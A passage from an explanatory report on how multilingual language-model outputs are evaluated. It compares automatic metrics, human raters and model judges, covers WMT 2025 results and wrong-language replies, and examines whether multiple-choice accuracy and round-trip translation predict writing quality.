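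To test it, Alam and colleagues collected human ratings for 8,617 texts from existing datasets. Two people rated each text. The texts cover question answering, translation, summarisation, paraphrasing and headline writing in Arabic, Assamese, Bengali, English, Hindi and Nepali. Few languages have all the tasks. For example, the paraphrases are all in English, and Nepali has only question answering.

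The table compares the best version of OmniScore with two of Google's cheaper models, which Alam and colleagues prompted to give the same scores. Each number is the average distance from the human rating, so lower is better.

| Texts | OmniScore | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Headlines | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Question answering | 0.66 | 0.97 | 1.15 |
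| Translation | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrases | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Summaries | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Hindi | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Nepali | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Assamese | 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Bengali | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Arabic | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

OmniScore came closer to the human ratings except on summaries and in Arabic. GPT-4.1's ratings of the training data may explain the result on summaries. It rated the informativeness of the training summaries at only 1.62 on average, while people rated the test summaries at 4.24, so OmniScore probably learned to score summaries too low. This may also partly explain the Arabic result, since half of the Arabic texts were summaries.

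OmniScore's lead in average error is less impressive than it looks, because most of the human ratings were 4 or 5, with an average of 4.33. A program that gave every text 4.3 might also come fairly close to the human ratings, without distinguishing good texts from bad. A judge that ranked every text correctly but always scored one point lower than people would have an average error of 1.0, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Correlations would show which metric is better at telling texts apart, but the main comparison reports only errors. On a looser measure, 74% of OmniScore's ratings were within one point of the human score, compared with 73% for Gemini 3 Flash. OmniScore had also been trained on other texts from the same datasets, and the Gemini models had not.

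OmniScore's advantage in cost and speed is clearer. It took about three seconds and three cents to score 1,000 texts, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took more than five minutes and 35 cents. It always gives the same text the same score. A developer could run it on every version of a model and use human raters or a stronger judge only for the important versions. But Alam and colleagues warn that it probably shares GPT-4.1's preferences and errors, and may be less reliable in low-resource languages and on long documents. Few of the texts in their test were bad, so the results don't show how well OmniScore would detect poor Assamese.

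### Where these metrics are still useful

Translation with a good reference is the best case for both kinds of metric. The source largely fixes the content, so the output and the reference should mean the same thing, and trained metrics can learn from thousands of human ratings, at least in large languages. Even here, metrics can become inadequate as systems improve. Kreutzer and colleagues recount that metrics that were adequate for statistical translation systems stopped working well on the better neural systems that replaced them.

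A developer can also use overlap and trained metrics to track one system over time. If the test set, references and scoring program stay the same, many of the distortions affect the old and new versions alike. A fall in chrF from 55 to 48 after an update would be a good reason to read the outputs. Comparing numbers from different laboratories is riskier. Kreutzer and colleagues found that some report BLEU, others chrF and others COMET-22 for the same translation test.

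A trained metric tracks human ratings only as long as nobody tunes the system to that metric. Some translation systems generate several candidates and keep the one that scores highest on a trained metric. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favour such systems, and they leave the official ranking to human raters.

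The third use of overlap metrics is catching gross failures. A model may return an empty answer, stop halfway, repeat one sentence or reply in English when asked for Amharic. An overlap metric will usually score such outputs very low. This makes it useful alongside a trained metric, which may give a fluent but irrelevant text a good score.

### What the scores leave out

A factual error such as a wrong dose lowers an overlap score even less in a long text than in a short answer. In a patient leaflet, writing 500 mg instead of 50 mg hardly changes chrF, but adding a true and helpful fact that isn't in the reference lowers precision. OmniScore's faithfulness score addresses accuracy more directly, but only by predicting the score GPT-4.1 would have given, and as a small model it has little factual knowledge for correcting GPT-4.1's errors.

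Register, the level of formality, also depends on small differences. A German clinic that addresses an adult patient as *du* instead of *Sie* will seem rude or childish to many readers. In a long letter, this choice affects only the pronouns and some verb forms, and an overlap metric penalizes those changes no more than harmless synonyms.

Naturalness is even harder to measure, because the reference may be a translation that follows English phrasing. An output with the same stiff phrasing will then match the reference better than a sentence a native speaker would write. Trained metrics depend less on exact wording, but they learn from human ratings, so they can reward naturalness only as much as the raters did.

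Usefulness depends on what the reader needs. If a model writes the Swahili notice about Siti's swimming lessons but leaves out the location, the notice could share nearly all its words with a reference and still be useless to parents.

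## Human raters and model judges for open-ended answers

A Swahili speaker would see at once that the notice about Siti's swimming lessons lacks a location. Testers therefore have people rate open-ended answers, or they prompt a language model, called a model judge, to grade or compare other models' outputs. Model judges are cheap and fast, but they may be too weak in a language to grade writing in it.

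### What raters have to decide

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, had people score open-ended answers from 1 to 7 for instruction following, naturalness and coherence. For summaries, they replaced instruction following with coverage of the main points and faithfulness to the source. Separate scores help show what is wrong with a text. The notice without a location could get 7 for naturalness and still lose points for instruction following. How many it loses depends on whether the rater considers the location a detail or an important point, because under the rubric an answer that misses "some details" gets 5 and one that misses "important points" gets 3.

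Translation researchers often have raters mark errors instead. In Error Span Annotation, raters highlight each error, label it minor or major, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a more detailed scheme, raters also assign each error to a category, and the score is the sum of the penalties, with 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Developers can see from the marked errors what to fix, but adding up penalties favours short texts, which have less room for errors. This matters little in translation, where every system works from the same source, but on an open-ended task a model could score well by writing two safe sentences.

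Raters can also read two answers to the same request and choose the better one or declare a tie, as in Chatbot Arena. They don't have to decide what a score of 5 means, but their choice doesn't show whether the better answer is any good. In Chatbot Arena's 2024 data, Kreutzer and colleagues found that 27% to 43% of comparisons ended in a tie, depending on the language. In the six most common languages, the average share of ties rose from 29% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. Choosing between two answers becomes less informative as models get closer in quality.

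### From choices to a ranking

For two models, the usual summary is the difference in win rates. A model that wins 60 of 100 comparisons, loses 25 and ties 15 leads by 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35.

With dozens of models, some pairs never meet. Ranking sites then commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and assumes that the ratings determine how often one model beats another. On the scale familiar from chess:

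P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C in 76% of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them directly. The formula assumes that quality lies on a single scale, so it fits badly if A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kreutzer and colleagues note that such cycles are common in these evaluations.

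The ratings are also purely relative. A model rated 1,200 in both Hindi and German would stand equally far above or below its competitors in each language, even if all the models, including this one, wrote poor Hindi.

### Why scores are hard to compare between languages

Scores from 1 to 7 look absolute, but each language has its own raters, who may be stricter or use less of the scale. In the summary ratings that Kocmi and colleagues collected, Claude 4 Sonnet came first in both German and Spanish, and Mistral 7B came last in both:

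| Language | Claude 4 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 6.54 | 3.43 |
| Spanish | 5.86 | 3.89 |

Claude was rated lower in Spanish than in German and Mistral was rated higher, more likely because the people rating Spanish avoided both ends of the scale than because the models' quality differed. The summaries also covered different reviews, and raters saw only 18 summaries from each model in each language, so chance may explain some of the difference.

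A tester could subtract each language's average score to remove differences in how strict the raters are, but this would also remove any real difference in how well the models write the two languages. Having bilingual raters grade texts in both languages works better, though they are hard to find for pairs such as Igbo and Korean.

### How models ranked at WMT 2025

These ratings come from a multilingual test that WMT, the machine translation conference, organised in 2025. It covers 30 languages, though no sub-task except translation uses all of them. No valid entries arrived, so Kocmi and colleagues ran 20 well-known models themselves. The test has five sub-tasks:

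- Translation of news, literature, speech and other texts.
- Linguistic reasoning, with puzzles from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad. The model works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples, with instructions in one of 15 languages.
- Open-ended generation, with 100 requests such as a news report on a new shopping centre. Models first adapted the requests to each country, and native speakers then edited them.
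- Cross-lingual summarisation, where the model summarises product or restaurant reviews, usually in several languages, in one of 14 languages.
- Judging, where the model grades outputs from the translation, open-ended and summarisation sub-tasks.

The table shows the average results of some of the models on the first four. Human raters gave the open-ended and summary scores. The translation score is an average rank from automatic metrics and judges, where 1 is best.

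| Model | Translation (rank) | Puzzles (out of 100) | Open-ended (1–7) | Summaries (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.02 | 36.3 | 6.09 | 6.05 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1.51 | 23.4 | 6.13 | 5.99 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.62 | 23.6 | 5.97 | 5.72 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86 | 29.7 | 5.96 | 5.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.05 | 16.5 | 5.87 | 5.72 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 7.32 | 15.3 | 5.70 | 5.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.81 | 10.8 | 5.21 | 4.52 |
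| Mistral 7B | 18.57 | 2.6 | 4.27 | 3.48 |

The large models led on all four tasks, but the size of the lead varied. Gemma 3 12B scored less than half as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the puzzles but only 0.22 points lower on open-ended writing. Either Gemma writes nearly as well, or the raters' seven-point scale was too coarse to show the difference.

On open-ended answers, every model scored lowest for naturalness. Naturalness scores also varied the most between models, from 5.94 for GPT 4.1 to 3.88 for Mistral 7B. An answer can therefore do what the user asked and be sensibly ordered but still sound foreign.

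Human ratings also exposed problems that the automatic translation ranking had missed. When asked to translate into Egyptian Arabic, models mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and DeepSeek V3 did much worse in Serbian than its rank suggested. GPT 4.1, one of the judges used to produce the automatic ranking, came second in it.

Current models would probably score higher. The next edition, WMT26 (2026), looked for ways to make small multilingual models. Its test set covers 24 languages and three sub-tasks.

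### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A judge's prompt usually contains the user's request, the answer, a rubric and an instruction on how to reply. For naturalness, Kocmi and colleagues gave the judges the same rubric as the human raters. In short, it reads:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 7 | Fluent; a native speaker might have written it |
| 5 | Noticeable slips that hardly hinder understanding |
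| 3 | Several grammatical errors; understanding takes effort |
| 1 | Incomprehensible, or not in the requested language |

The prompt names the language and tells the judge to return only the score. Software reads the number and averages it with the others.

The sentence *Siti kinawafundisha wasichana wa kijiji yake* has two agreement errors, which suggests a score of 3, but a reader understands it at once, which suggests 5. Two careful Swahili speakers could disagree about which score to give. A judge that doesn't recognise the errors would give it 7.

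The tester can vary this procedure, for example by having the judge write out its reasoning before giving a score, compare two answers, or check an answer against a list of required points. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine kinds of prompt with four openly available judges on texts in 27 languages. Across all tasks, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the kind of prompt explained 1.2%. The interaction between the two explained another 5.6%, so a prompt that improves one judge may make another worse.

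### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, a tester has native speakers grade a sample of the same outputs, ideally without seeing the judge's verdicts, and measures the agreement. Kocmi and colleagues counted how often the judge and the people ranked two models in the same order. They also counted how often the two agreed on which of two answers to the same request was better, or that the answers were equally good.

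| Judge | Open-ended: models | Open-ended: answers | Summaries: models | Summaries: answers | Translation: models | Translation: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 95% | 57% | 91% | 51% | 83% | 49% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95% | 56% | – | – | 82% | 36% |
| Command A | 93% | 57% | 91% | 50% | 80% | 39% |
| Qwen3 235B | 91% | 57% | 89% | 49% | 78% | 38% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 73% | 50% | 78% | 40% | 73% | 28% |
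| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 44% | 72% | 39% | 66% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 45% | 71% | 37% | 54% | 29% |

Large judges rank models well because their mistakes on single answers partly cancel out over hundreds of answers, and because many of the models differ a lot in quality. On single answers, even the best judges agree with people only about half the time, though random guessing among the three possible outcomes would agree about a third of the time. But a judge that gave every answer the same score would also agree with people whenever they rated two answers as tied. GPT 4.1 came close to doing this on summaries. For every quality, it gave perfect scores to almost all the outputs of four to nine models.

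A developer can therefore use a strong judge to decide which of two models writes better on average, but the judge is unreliable for deciding whether a particular medical leaflet is good enough to publish. The percentages also pool several languages, so they could hide a language in which the judge does badly.

### Agreement by language and resource level

Hada and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's scores with people's in nine languages. According to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) gathered 90,000 human and 30,000 model evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. The model judge and the people agreed fairly well on which of two answers was better, but less when they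 scored single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia.

In a later study, Kreutzer and colleagues still found only weak agreement between four model judges and Chatbot Arena users in 18 languages other than English, using 200 comparisons for each language. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, was 0.28 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for Command A, 0.25 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.20 for Aya Expanse 32B. GPT-4o and Command A were each the best judge in six languages, GPT-4 Turbo in five and Aya in one. Arena users vote for many reasons, so two users might not agree with each other much more than the judges agreed with them.

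Xiyan Fu and Wei Liu (2025) tested whether five model judges gave the same content the same verdict in 25 languages. Agreement between languages was only about 0.3 (Fleiss' κ) and was lower in low-resource languages. Larger judges and those with multilingual training were no more consistent. The low κ may exaggerate the inconsistency, since Mehrabi and colleagues found in similar data that κ can fall towards zero when nearly all scores are high, even if the judges mostly agree.

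Their own results should be interpreted with similar care. Most of the texts they used were references written by people, which a good judge should score highly in every language. For translations, average scores on a five-point scale differed by at most 0.13 points across the four high-resource languages and by up to 1.60 points across the low-resource ones. But the low-resource group has many more languages and includes a large set of real machine translations, which vary in quality. When that set was excluded, the share of variation in translation scores explained by language fell from 32.5% to 3%. For summaries, all of which were human references, the spread was 0.41 points across high-resource languages and 0.51 across low-resource ones.

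The machine translations provide better evidence because people had rated them. Across 12,565 translations covering 11 African languages, the judges' scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.22 and 0.46. Writing the instructions in the language under test instead of English raised Gemma 3's correlation from 0.41 to 0.46 but lowered Aya Expanse's from 0.33 to 0.22. Native speakers had checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, so poorly translated prompts may account for part of Aya's drop.

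Model judges do better when the verdict is a simple label. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with those of bilingual annotators on 3,000 outputs and reports an average Cohen's κ of 0.64. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a newer judge, Gemma 4 31B, labelled whether models had refused a request. Native speakers of five Indian languages each reviewed 320 of its labels and agreed with almost all of them, except in Telugu. The Telugu reviewer rejected 68 labels, all for compliant answers that the judge had marked as refusals, and 46 of these came from four prompts. The reviewers saw the judge's label before deciding, which may have raised agreement.

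Recognising a refusal takes far less knowledge of a language than noticing a wrong noun class. In the voice-agent test by Ray and colleagues, the judge was much worse at detecting unnatural phrasing in Hindi than in Spanish. So a judge that is reliable on safety labels in Hindi still needs a separate check before it grades Hindi prose.

Adding more judges doesn't replace checking them against human ratings, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared 42 judges with about 87,600 human labels in eight Indian languages, and warns that judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people.

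Many researchers do not check their model judges in the languages where checking is most needed. The survey examined 33 papers that used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with people or other trusted labels in at least one language. In eight, they made no such comparison, including three in which the judge graded answers in low-resource languages. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English.

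### Long answers, fluent answers and the judge's own style

Even in English, model judges tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, answers in a particular position, and text they generated themselves. According to the survey, these biases are likely to grow when a judge is weaker in the language. A judge that can't determine whether a Yoruba answer is correct can still favor it for its length and neat formatting.

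A judge model that prefers its own text is a particular problem in low-resource languages. Few models can write in these languages, so the judge is often one of the models under test or a closely related one. Watts and colleagues found signs of this bias in their GPT judge.

Testers can reduce some of these effects by running each comparison in both orders and counting it as a tie if the verdict changes. They can also compare win rates among answers of similar length. If a model's lead disappears, the judge was probably favoring longer answers.

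Fluency needs a different test, in which a speaker of the language adds errors to good texts. One version of the notice could say wrongly, but in perfect Swahili, that Siti teaches fishing. Another could have the right facts but the wrong agreement markers. If a judge scores the first version as highly as the original for accuracy, it is responding to style. If it scores the second as highly as the original for naturalness, its Swahili isn't good enough for the job.

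### IndQA: expert criteria and a model grader

A judge's task becomes easier if experts specify in advance what a good answer contains. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test built this way, with 2,278 questions on ten areas of Indian culture and everyday life, from food and sport to law and literature. It covers 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, all native-level speakers, who wrote the questions themselves instead of translating them. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.

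Each criterion is worth a number of points. A model grader marks each one as met or unmet, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the answer meets the first two, it scores 80%. The grader therefore makes several narrow decisions instead of one broad judgment, and a reader can see where an answer lost points. But an answer written in clumsy Odia loses no points for it unless a criterion covers the writing itself.

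OpenAI states two caveats about IndQA. First, the questions differ between languages, so the benchmark is meant for tracking progress within a family of models, not for comparing languages. Second, it includes only questions that most of OpenAI's strongest models at the time had failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for scores to improve, but it puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against competitors' models, which were not used to select the questions.

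The selection could also have kept some questions because the grader wrongly rejected good answers. Review by other experts makes this less likely, but a published comparison of the grader's and the experts' judgments in each language would settle it.

### Replies in the wrong language or script

A reply can fail regardless of its quality if it is in a language the user didn't ask for. The Language Confusion Benchmark, which Kelly Marchisio and colleagues published in 2024, measures this in 15 languages. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) describes its two settings, in which the request is either in the language of the expected reply or in English with an instruction to reply in another language. The main measure, the line-level pass rate, is the share of replies in which a language-identification program classifies every line as the right language.

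Researchers also count single words. *TLPO* (2026) defines two such measures:

word pass rate = words entirely in the right script / all words

response pass rate = replies without any word in the wrong script / all replies

Suppose a model writes ten replies of 100 words in Hindi. If one reply contains 20 English words in Latin letters, the word pass rate is 98% and the response pass rate is 90%. If every reply contains two such words, the word pass rate is still 98%, but the response pass rate is 0%. Testers should report both measures because the word pass rate alone doesn't show whether the English is confined to one reply or appears in all of them.

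Checking a reply's script is simple, but it can't distinguish Swahili from English, and it counts "WhatsApp" in a Hindi sentence as an error. For languages that share a script, *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) uses the program fastText to identify the language of each line and of the whole reply. Such programs are less reliable on short lines and closely related varieties. They may fail to detect Modern Standard Arabic used in place of Egyptian Arabic, an error the WMT raters noticed.

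Strong models rarely use the wrong script. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) gives these shares of replies with stray characters in a translation test:

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Smaller models can still fail badly under particular conditions. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added irrelevant Hindi text to English trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B switched to Hindi script in 58.2% of its answers, while four other small models did so in 1.2% or less. In *MTVA-Bench*, a much newer model, Qwen3.8 27B, wrote mostly in Latin letters in 43 of 60 Hindi conversations. This might be acceptable in a chat, since many Hindi speakers type that way, but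 it is a serious fault in a voice agent because Hindi speech software can't pronounce the text properly.

A quality score can hide the fact that a model replied in the wrong language. Under the WMT rubric, such a reply gets 1, the same as gibberish. In the summarisation task, Command R7B wrote Polish when asked for Czech, and Kocmi and colleagues left it out of the human ratings. A developer would fix this differently from bad Czech, so evaluators should report the rate of wrong-language replies separately.

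### Practices from translation research

Translation researchers have argued about how to rate texts for decades, and Kreutzer and colleagues recommend several of their habits for testing language models.

The first is to use prompts that people wrote in the language under test, because translated ones can favour some models. Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Gemma 2 9B on original prompts and on versions that had gone through machine translation, using GPT-4o as the judge. Aya's average lead grew by only 0.02 when Google Translate did the translation, but by 0.14, from 0.18 to 0.32, when Aya Expanse 32B, a larger model from the same family, did it. Where translation is unavoidable, they advise testers to correct the translations and report their quality. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) supports this advice. It found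 that translation errors are associated with lower accuracy, even after allowing for faults in the English originals.

Significance tests help testers distinguish real differences between models from chance. On 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, Aya Expanse 8B's win rate exceeded Qwen2.5 7B's by an average of 0.49, but the difference ranged from −0.21 in English to 0.93 in Hebrew. A few Hebrew prompts were enough to show a real difference, while 300 Chinese prompts were not. If two models were equally good and never tied, their win rates on 500 prompts would differ by at least 0.09 in about one test in 20. A tester comparing two such models in 23 languages should therefore expect about one false alarm. Requiring stronger evidence in each language would prevent most false alarms. With very large samples, a difference can be statistically significant but too small for any reader to notice.

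Kreutzer and colleagues also advise reporting results by language and task, because an average can lead readers to choose the wrong model. On a European leaderboard, Mixtral 8x7B came second of five models overall but fourth in the languages with the fewest speakers. Comparing results by type of prompt prevents a similar mistake. Aya had a large average lead over Qwen, but Qwen was better at mathematics and puzzles and tended to win on long prompts.

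Testers should publish the exact prompts, the models' outputs, the scores, the code and the version of the judge. Changing the judge, its prompt or the order of the answers can change which model wins, so without these details nobody can tell whether two laboratories' results are comparable. Providers also withdraw old models, so a result that depends on last year's judge may be impossible to repeat. If the outputs are public, other researchers can grade them again with a better judge or show them to native speakers.

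## Whether multiple-choice accuracy predicts generation quality

Judging written answers takes native speakers or a model judge that reads the language well, and for many languages testers have neither. They could avoid much of this work if multiple-choice accuracy predicted how well a model writes. It may not, because picking an answer is easier than producing one, and because accuracy also rises with knowledge and reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scores about 7 points higher on Global-MMLU when it reasons at length before answering. Its vocabulary and grammar are the same in both settings, so most of the gain probably comes from better reasoning.

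### The same questions with and without options

Anthropic tested its models on structural biology in English, asking them what a molecule does given only data on its structure. The test has two versions, a multiple-choice one with many wrong options and one without options.

| Model | Multiple choice | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.3% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 24.7% |
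| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.9% | 17.9% |

Guessing explains little of this gap, because chance accuracy is low when there are many options. But Anthropic does not say whether the two variants contain the same questions or how it graded the free answers, so the options may not explain the whole 60 points. The three models rank in the same order on both variants, so someone could have used the multiple-choice scores to choose between them. But those scores would have been a badly misleading estimate of how often a model would answer a biologist's question correctly.

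In an older experiment, Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and ChatGLM-6B the same 100 Chinese questions on pregnancy and infant care in two formats, once with four options and once with an instruction to answer in one sentence. People graded the sentences as right or wrong. All three models did better with options. The correlation between answering a question correctly in one format and in the other was 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.33 for ChatGLM. The paper also used English questions, but not in this comparison.

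Because the two formats differ in difficulty, these correlations would be below 1 even if both drew on the same knowledge. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right with options and 50% without, and everything it can answer freely it also gets right with options. The correlation is then only 0.5. Multiple-choice results on single questions are also unstable. When Li and colleagues kept the correct option last and swapped the first two wrong ones on a larger set of 344 such questions, ChatGLM's accuracy changed by 11.6 points.

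In newer English experiments, Chandak and colleagues also found large drops in accuracy when models weren't given answer options. All these comparisons measure only whether an answer is right, so a model could do well on both formats and still write clumsy Chinese.

### Gains that accuracy misses

Another way to test the link is to train models and see whether accuracy and writing improve together. The table gives results for each way Mora and colleagues rewrote their translated training prompts. They made the more local and more difficult versions from the more natural one. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each model's creative writing to that of the model trained on plain translations.

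| Training prompts | Global-MMLU | INCLUDE | Writing preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translations | 52.5% | 47.0% | – |
| More natural | 53.1% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| More local | 57.9% | 50.8% | 66.1% |
| More difficult | 54.5% | 51.2% | 64.6% |
| Half local, half difficult | 57.2% | 51.8% | 66.9% |

Global-MMLU accuracy puts the four rewritten versions in almost the same order as the judge does, so it gives some indication of writing quality here. But most of the improvement in writing came with the more natural prompts, when neither multiple-choice test showed a clear gain. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that making the prompts more natural had no effect. The four versions differ only slightly in the last column, and those differences depend on one judge.

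### Round-trip translation and user ratings

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) compared test scores with user ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They used three open models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. They chose models of similar strength because otherwise the largest models might have come first on every test, whatever it measured.

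In round-trip translation, a model translates an English text into another language and then translates the result back into English. A judge compares the final text with the original. The method needs no reference translation, and the judge only has to read English, so it doesn't need to be good at the language under test. The comparison used Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish.

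The table shows how closely each test's ranking of the six models matched their ranking by user ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Test | Task | Rank correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE | Pick answers to local exam questions | −0.26 |
| MT-AIME24 | Solve translated competition mathematics | −0.09 |
| Round-trip translation | Translate out of English and back | 0.94 |

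Reasoning versions of the models scored much higher than the ordinary versions on INCLUDE and MT-AIME24, leading by more than 20 points in mathematics, but users rated them no higher, and sometimes lower. Scores on the two tests correlated much more strongly with scores on English tests of similar skills than with user ratings. The rank correlation was 0.94 between MT-AIME24 and a newer English edition of the same competition, and 0.83 between INCLUDE and MMLU-Pro.

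Skorobogat and colleagues also classified the errors that the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B made in 11 languages. In French, Russian and Thai, every wrong answer in mathematics came from faulty reasoning rather than misunderstanding the problem. On INCLUDE, missing or wrong facts caused more than 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese. Four other models showed a similar pattern. Misunderstanding rarely caused more than a quarter of a model's mathematics errors in any language, or more than a tenth of its errors on INCLUDE.

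These percentages make missing facts and language problems look easier to separate than they are. A model that doesn't recognise a Bengali term may give the same wrong answer as one that never learned the fact. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that models can often recall a fact in one language but not in another, so a gap in knowledge can depend on the language. They add that models mostly reason in English whatever the language of the question. But on INCLUDE, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B always reasoned in the language of the question.

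The error analysis is still good evidence that these strong models usually understand the questions. If they do, differences between their scores are weak evidence of differences in their command of the language. This wouldn't hold for a weak model that misreads half the questions.

### How much six models can prove

The rank correlation for six models is easy to compute by hand. For each model, one takes the difference d between its two ranks, and then:

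rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / 210

The 0.94 for round-trip translation means that it ranked the models in the same order as the user ratings, except that two neighbouring models were swapped. Each of those two has d² = 1, so the result is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Only six of the 720 possible orders of six models match a given order that well or better, so the probability of such a close match by chance is 6/720, or about 0.008.

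With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The correlation for round-trip translation reaches this threshold, but the results for INCLUDE and MT-AIME24 are compatible with a wide range of true values. For INCLUDE, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 0.7, so the negative correlation isn't evidence that better INCLUDE scores go with worse writing, and the data don't rule out a fairly strong positive relation. Even the correlation of 0.83 between INCLUDE and MMLU-Pro falls just short of significance.

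The six models also form three closely related pairs, so they provide less information than six unrelated models would. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge the small number and use the correlations to show a contrast in direction. They also rely on the error analysis and on the finding that reasoning raised test scores but not user ratings in all three families. That finding is harder to dismiss than the correlations alone.

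User ratings are an imperfect standard too. Someone who asks for a computer program in German will mostly judge the program, and users may also reward length or neat formatting. How well a test predicts the ratings may therefore not show how well it measures the quality of the German.

Round-trip translation can also miss errors in the intermediate text. A model might translate "Siti teaches the girls of her village" as *Siti kinawafundisha wasichana wa kijiji yake*, which has two agreement errors. The same model can easily translate this back into the original English and get full marks. To check for such weaknesses, the researchers ran a separate test on 60 passages with idioms, ambiguous words and shifts in tone. It ranked models much as the main test did. They also noticed that strong models often carry awkward wording through to the end instead of repairing it. These findings make the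 rankings more credible, but only native speakers' ratings of the intermediate texts could show whether high scores go with natural writing.

### Longer chains and rarer languages

The benchmark that came out of this work, Lost in Translation (LiT), covers more languages. It has 200 English texts, including academic abstracts, slang and passages whose meaning depends on politeness or implication. Each text goes through eight different chains of four languages before returning to English. One chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. The judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, deducts points as in Multidimensional Quality Metrics, with a further level of 25 points for critical errors, and a text passes if it keeps at least 80 of 100 points. These are the shares of texts that passed:

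| Model | Three high-resource chains | Three medium-resource chains | Two low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (ordinary) | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B (ordinary) | 89.0% | 81.3% | 32.0% |
| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 89.8% | 80.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 80.0% | 61.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (ordinary) | 81.3% | 57.7% | 1.0% |

Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2 perform reasonably well in the high-resource chains but fail almost completely in the low-resource ones. On Global-MMLU, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 5 points lower in the low-resource languages than in English. The models, languages and scales differ, so the drops aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is what one would expect if writing a low-resource language is much harder than recognising an answer in it.

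However, the chains exaggerate the collapse. A text goes through five translations, so if each had an independent 80% chance of leaving it usable, only 0.8⁵ = 33% would pass. A single unfamiliar language can ruin the result. In the African chain, 60% of Gemma's texts passed, but only 4% did in the South American one, which includes Quechua and Guarani. DeepSeek's 1% therefore doesn't mean it can't write Swahili. Skorobogat and colleagues recommend testing the languages separately in future work.

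LiT scores also depend partly on reasoning. Over all eight chains, reasoning raised Kimi K2's score from 45.0% to 56.6% and Qwen3 235B's from 42.9% to 53.2%, but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's from 52.4% to 51.4%. On the informal texts, reasoning lowered DeepSeek's score by about 9 points and raised Kimi's by about 15. The user ratings don't show whether these changes reflect better or worse writing in the low-resource languages, because the comparison with users covered only seven well-resourced ones.

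### Two copies of a model in conversation

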